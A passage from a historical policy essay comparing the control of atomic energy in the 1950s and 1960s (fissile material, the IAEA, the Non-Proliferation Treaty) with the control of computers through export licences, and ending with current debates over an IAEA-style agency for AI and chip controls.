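But von Neumann was arguing against people who expected a ban to solve the problem permanently, and his argument leaves room for barriers that last a few years. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission was deciding which information to release and which companies could own reactors. Von Neumann was helping to maintain these restrictions while telling the readers of Fortune that no such restrictions would last. The two positions are consistent if the purpose of the restrictions was to gain time.

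### What a bomb-maker could not buy

The best reply to von Neumann is that his evidence concerned secrets, and an atomic bomb also requires fissile material. Once someone tells a secret, nobody can take it back, but knowing how to build a bomb doesn't supply the plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of it, and a person who knew everything about the design could not have built the bomb without that metal.

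A bomb can be made from plutonium or enriched uranium. Reactors make plutonium by exposing uranium to neutrons, and chemists then have to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is only about 0.7% of natural uranium, to the roughly 90% a bomb needs. Uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the rest of the uranium, so the American wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated it using the small difference in weight.

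The plant combined uranium with fluorine to make a gas. A molecule of the gas weighs 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains the commoner uranium-238. The lighter molecules move slightly faster and so pass through a porous barrier slightly more often. The advantage is the square root of the ratio of the weights:

√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

Each pass through a barrier therefore improves the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. To go from 0.7 parts in 100 to 90 parts in 100, the ratio has to rise about 1,280-fold. The number of passes, *n*, follows from

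1.0043ⁿ = 1,280

which gives *n* ≈ 1,670, even if every barrier works perfectly. The Oak Ridge plant had nearly 3,000 stages in a building about half a mile long. Its power station could supply more than 200,000 kilowatts, over a thousand times as much as ENIAC used.

A computer-builder in 1950 faced nothing comparable. Shops sold the parts, and even for a large computer the main obstacles were skill and money. Von Neumann's figure of five years is a much better guide to computers than to bombs, because a rival computer-builder mainly lacked the knowledge.

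The reply has limits, because American officials overestimated the scarcity of uranium. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a secret American effort to monopolise the world's high-grade ore. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union had only poor ore and would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use it quickly. He and others expected the American monopoly on atomic weapons to last many years, but it ended in August 1949.

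They also overestimated how much they could detect from outside. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test a few days after the explosion, which showed that a test was hard to hide. But no one had been able to tell from the air how close the Soviet Union was to having a bomb, and the test surprised the American military. Finding a plutonium factory before it had made enough plutonium for a bomb required spies or inspectors.

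The useful and harmful uses of atomic energy remained closely linked even when the material was under guard. Britain's Calder Hall power station, which opened in 1956, supplied electricity to the public and plutonium to the weapons programme from the same reactors. Many later power stations used fuel enriched to about 4% uranium-235, which cannot explode. But by the industry's usual measure, producing that fuel takes roughly 60% of the work of making bomb material, because the early stages of enrichment have to process huge quantities of uranium-238.

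The reply therefore partly succeeds. Governments could restrict access to the material, and few owned it because it was hard to make. But they could not cleanly separate its use in power stations from its use in bombs.

### The two technologies in the 1950s

The table compares the two technologies as they stood in that decade.

| | Atomic energy | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, from enormous plants | Vacuum tubes, relays and later transistors, which manufacturers sold openly |
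| Detectability | Tests left dust in the air, but factories were harder to find | A large machine needed a room and a power supply, and neither revealed its program |
| Owners | Three governments had bombs in 1955 | Thousands of companies, universities and government offices by 1960 |
| Civilian value | Medical and research uses, with the first small power stations from 1954 | Payrolls, accounts, censuses and engineering from the start of the decade |
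| Source of harm | An explosion or radiation | A harmful use, a badly stated purpose or the loss of jobs |

The number of owners changed fastest. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that American manufacturers used only seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years, also about a thousandfold increase, or a doubling every year. An international inspector could have visited all seven in a fortnight, but inspecting 7,500 once a year would have required about 30 visits every working day for American manufacturing alone.

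The civilian value of computers also mattered because it determined how much harm a mistaken restriction would do. When Congress gave the government a monopoly of fissionable material in 1946, few businesses lost anything they already had. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the economic value of atomic energy was still unclear between 1943 and 1951. By contrast, Lyons, a British tea-shop company, was using its own computer in 1951 to calculate the value of its bakery's output. A law that confined computers to government laboratories would have harmed such companies immediately, and they would have objected.

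Because the harm came from a different source, restricting access to computers could achieve less than restricting access to plutonium. Guards who keep people from obtaining plutonium also keep them from exploding it, even without knowing their intentions. This does not work for a machine like the insurance company's computer, which could do the payroll by day and a missile calculation at night.

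Atomic energy was easier to enclose on all five features, so a successful fence around it would have been weak evidence that Berkeley's fence around robot machines could work. This doesn't mean atomic energy was less dangerous, and someone could reasonably have argued that it was more dangerous.

### Atomic control after 1953

The 1946 plans would have put dangerous atomic work under one international authority. President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, in a speech known as "Atoms for Peace". Countries with uranium and fissionable material would keep their weapons but give some of this material to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity.

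The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, though it never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described. According to CyberScoop, a bargain developed around it in which a country promises not to build a bomb and the agency helps it benefit from peaceful nuclear energy. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, told the publication that most states are "in it for the carrots", which include radiotherapy and help with power plants.

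The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made the promise general. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons but had to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member had to forgo nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check its nuclear material.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks largely by accounting that plutonium has not been diverted to weapons. Suppose a plant begins the year with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships out 990. It should have 50 left. If the inspectors measure only 47, they ask where the other three went. This method is weaker at large plants. If the measurements can be wrong by 1% of the 1,000 kilograms, ten kilograms could go missing without anyone being sure, and the agency assumes that eight might be enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore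 also use cameras and seals.

Accounting works for plutonium because any that arrives in one place has left another. But a programmer can copy a missile calculation onto a second tape and leave the first unchanged, so an inspector who counted the tapes in the library would find none missing. This may be the most fundamental reason why atomic controls did not suit computers, and it would have applied even if vacuum tubes had been as rare as plutonium.

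In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, but bombs were also expensive, and countries such as West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. It is impossible to say how many more countries would have built them without the treaty.

There were failures too. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor on the understanding that it would be used peacefully, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, used plutonium from the reactor in a 1974 nuclear test that it called peaceful. This was a strong example for von Neumann's argument, because a programme to spread the useful side of atomic energy had supplied the material for an explosion.

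On the other hand, he had claimed that only a near-perfect world authority could enforce a ban, and the treaty achieved a partial ban without one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it in the middle of the Cold War because each could already destroy the other, and both preferred that no other country join them. However, the treaty separated five countries from the rest rather than separating dangerous uses from useful ones.

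### Computers behind an export licence

Governments controlled computers mainly by restricting exports, and they set up no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. From about 1950 the United States and its allies agreed on lists of goods that their companies should not sell to the Soviet bloc without permission, and the lists came to include computers. An American company needed no licence to buy a computer for its own payroll.

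The United States sometimes applied the controls to its allies. In 1966 it refused to let the Control Data Corporation sell its 6600, then the world's fastest computer, to France for work on nuclear weapons. Officials considered the customer and the problem as well as the machine, which was close to what Berkeley had wanted in 1949. The refusal was also an attempt to strengthen nuclear controls by denying France the calculations it needed for a hydrogen bomb.

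France tested a hydrogen bomb anyway, in August 1968. The refusal also encouraged the French government to build up a domestic computer industry. Soviet engineers had been building computers since about 1950, and at the end of the 1960s they began copying IBM's System/360. The controls probably made both countries' work slower and more expensive, but they did not stop either country from getting computers or hydrogen bombs. The result was much closer to von Neumann's few years of delay than to a lasting separation.

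### Promise and peril in the 1960s

By the 1960s some writers were more interested in what kind of society would live with these machines than in which machines to restrict. Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology, complained in 1964 that the inventors of nuclear bombs and computers were the "pyramid builders of our own age". Hong explains that Mumford objected to large, centrally run systems, which had been weak because they depended on people who might disobey. Automation removed this weakness. Mumford grouped the bomb with the computer because both gave power to such systems, and he wanted to cut the systems back until people could intervene in them again.

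Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer, was much more cheerful. In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), he called the thinking machine the one "most fraught with promise and peril" of all the ancient dreams now coming true. He expected intelligent machines to improve themselves in "a kind of chain reaction", with new generations perhaps only months apart. Turing had used an atomic pile to make a similar point, but Clarke quoted I. J. Good on this subject, including Good's warning that building an ultraintelligent machine would be "playing with fire".

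Clarke compared the machines with thermonuclear weapons in one sentence. He thought the machines would force people to decide what human life was for, just as the weapons had forced them to face the realities of war after 5,000 years of pious talk. This is an odd use of the comparison, because Clarke focused on what people had learned from the bomb. He did not use it to discuss how much damage a machine could do.

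Clarke took the economic problem seriously. He thought automation had so far created more jobs than it destroyed, but he expected that long before the end of the twenty-first century even a superior person's talents would be as hard to sell as his muscles. Society would then have to organise itself around "full unemployment". Wiener had forecast something similar for about 1970. Clarke set the date much later, so the evidence against Wiener's forecast did not contradict his own.

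Clarke's remedy was to educate everyone to the level of an average college graduate within 50 years, so that people without work would not be bored. He did not suggest inspectors, treaties or licences. He imagined the most advanced machines living apart from people, in the sea or in orbit, and thought the two societies could coexist for centuries at least. He gave little reason for this beyond the example of the Amish, who live successfully inside a larger society whose technology they mostly reject. But the Amish depend on a government that tolerates them. Clarke did not explain why the machines would be as tolerant, or what people could do if they weren't.

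### The comparison since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA to the US Senate as a precedent, according to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. OpenAI wanted a similar body to restrict the release of AI systems, check safety standards and track the use of computing power, according to TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres liked the idea but said only member states could create such an agency. Afina and Lewis (2023) objected in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that AI and nuclear technology were very different.

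Zaidi and Dafoe had already listed many of the differences in their study of the Baruch Plan. Private companies lead the development of AI, it is already valuable across the economy, and its dangers are harder to picture than a ruined city. Zaidi and Dafoe also argued that inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits. Hatz still finds the analogy useful, partly because it is informative to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her review traces some of the boldest proposals to the planners of 1946 but does not discuss Berkeley or von Neumann.

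Governments have not agreed on an agency for AI. In February 2026 Guterres promoted a new UN scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, while the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global oversight of AI, according to Origo's *ENSZ főtitkár* (2026). In July Accascina's *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026) called for a UN technical presence where companies build AI, like the IAEA's in nuclear plants. AFP published *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) in September. In October Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

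The United States has returned to export controls. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes how the government barred foreigners from using two models made by the American company Anthropic, which then had to disable both. Two weeks later, according to Accascina, the government allowed about a hundred American institutions to use the more capable model. As with the French computer in 1966, the controls restricted who could use the technology.

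Advanced chips are the best candidate for the material that computers lacked in 1949. Training the most capable AI systems takes very many of them, and Hatz reports that supporters of controlling chips point to the small number of companies in the supply chain. The supply of vacuum tubes was not concentrated in this way. Inspectors could count chips in a data centre much as they account for plutonium, though chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive.

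But counting chips is not enough once training is over. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who obtains it can copy without the original going missing. Running a finished system also takes far fewer chips than training it. Controls on chips could therefore limit who builds the largest systems, and perhaps delay others by some years, but they would do much less about a system that had already leaked. They also wouldn't separate dangerous uses from useful ones, since the same chips can help to design a medicine or break into a bank. Chips make the comparison with atomic energy a good deal closer on material and number of owners, but very little closer on the source of harm.
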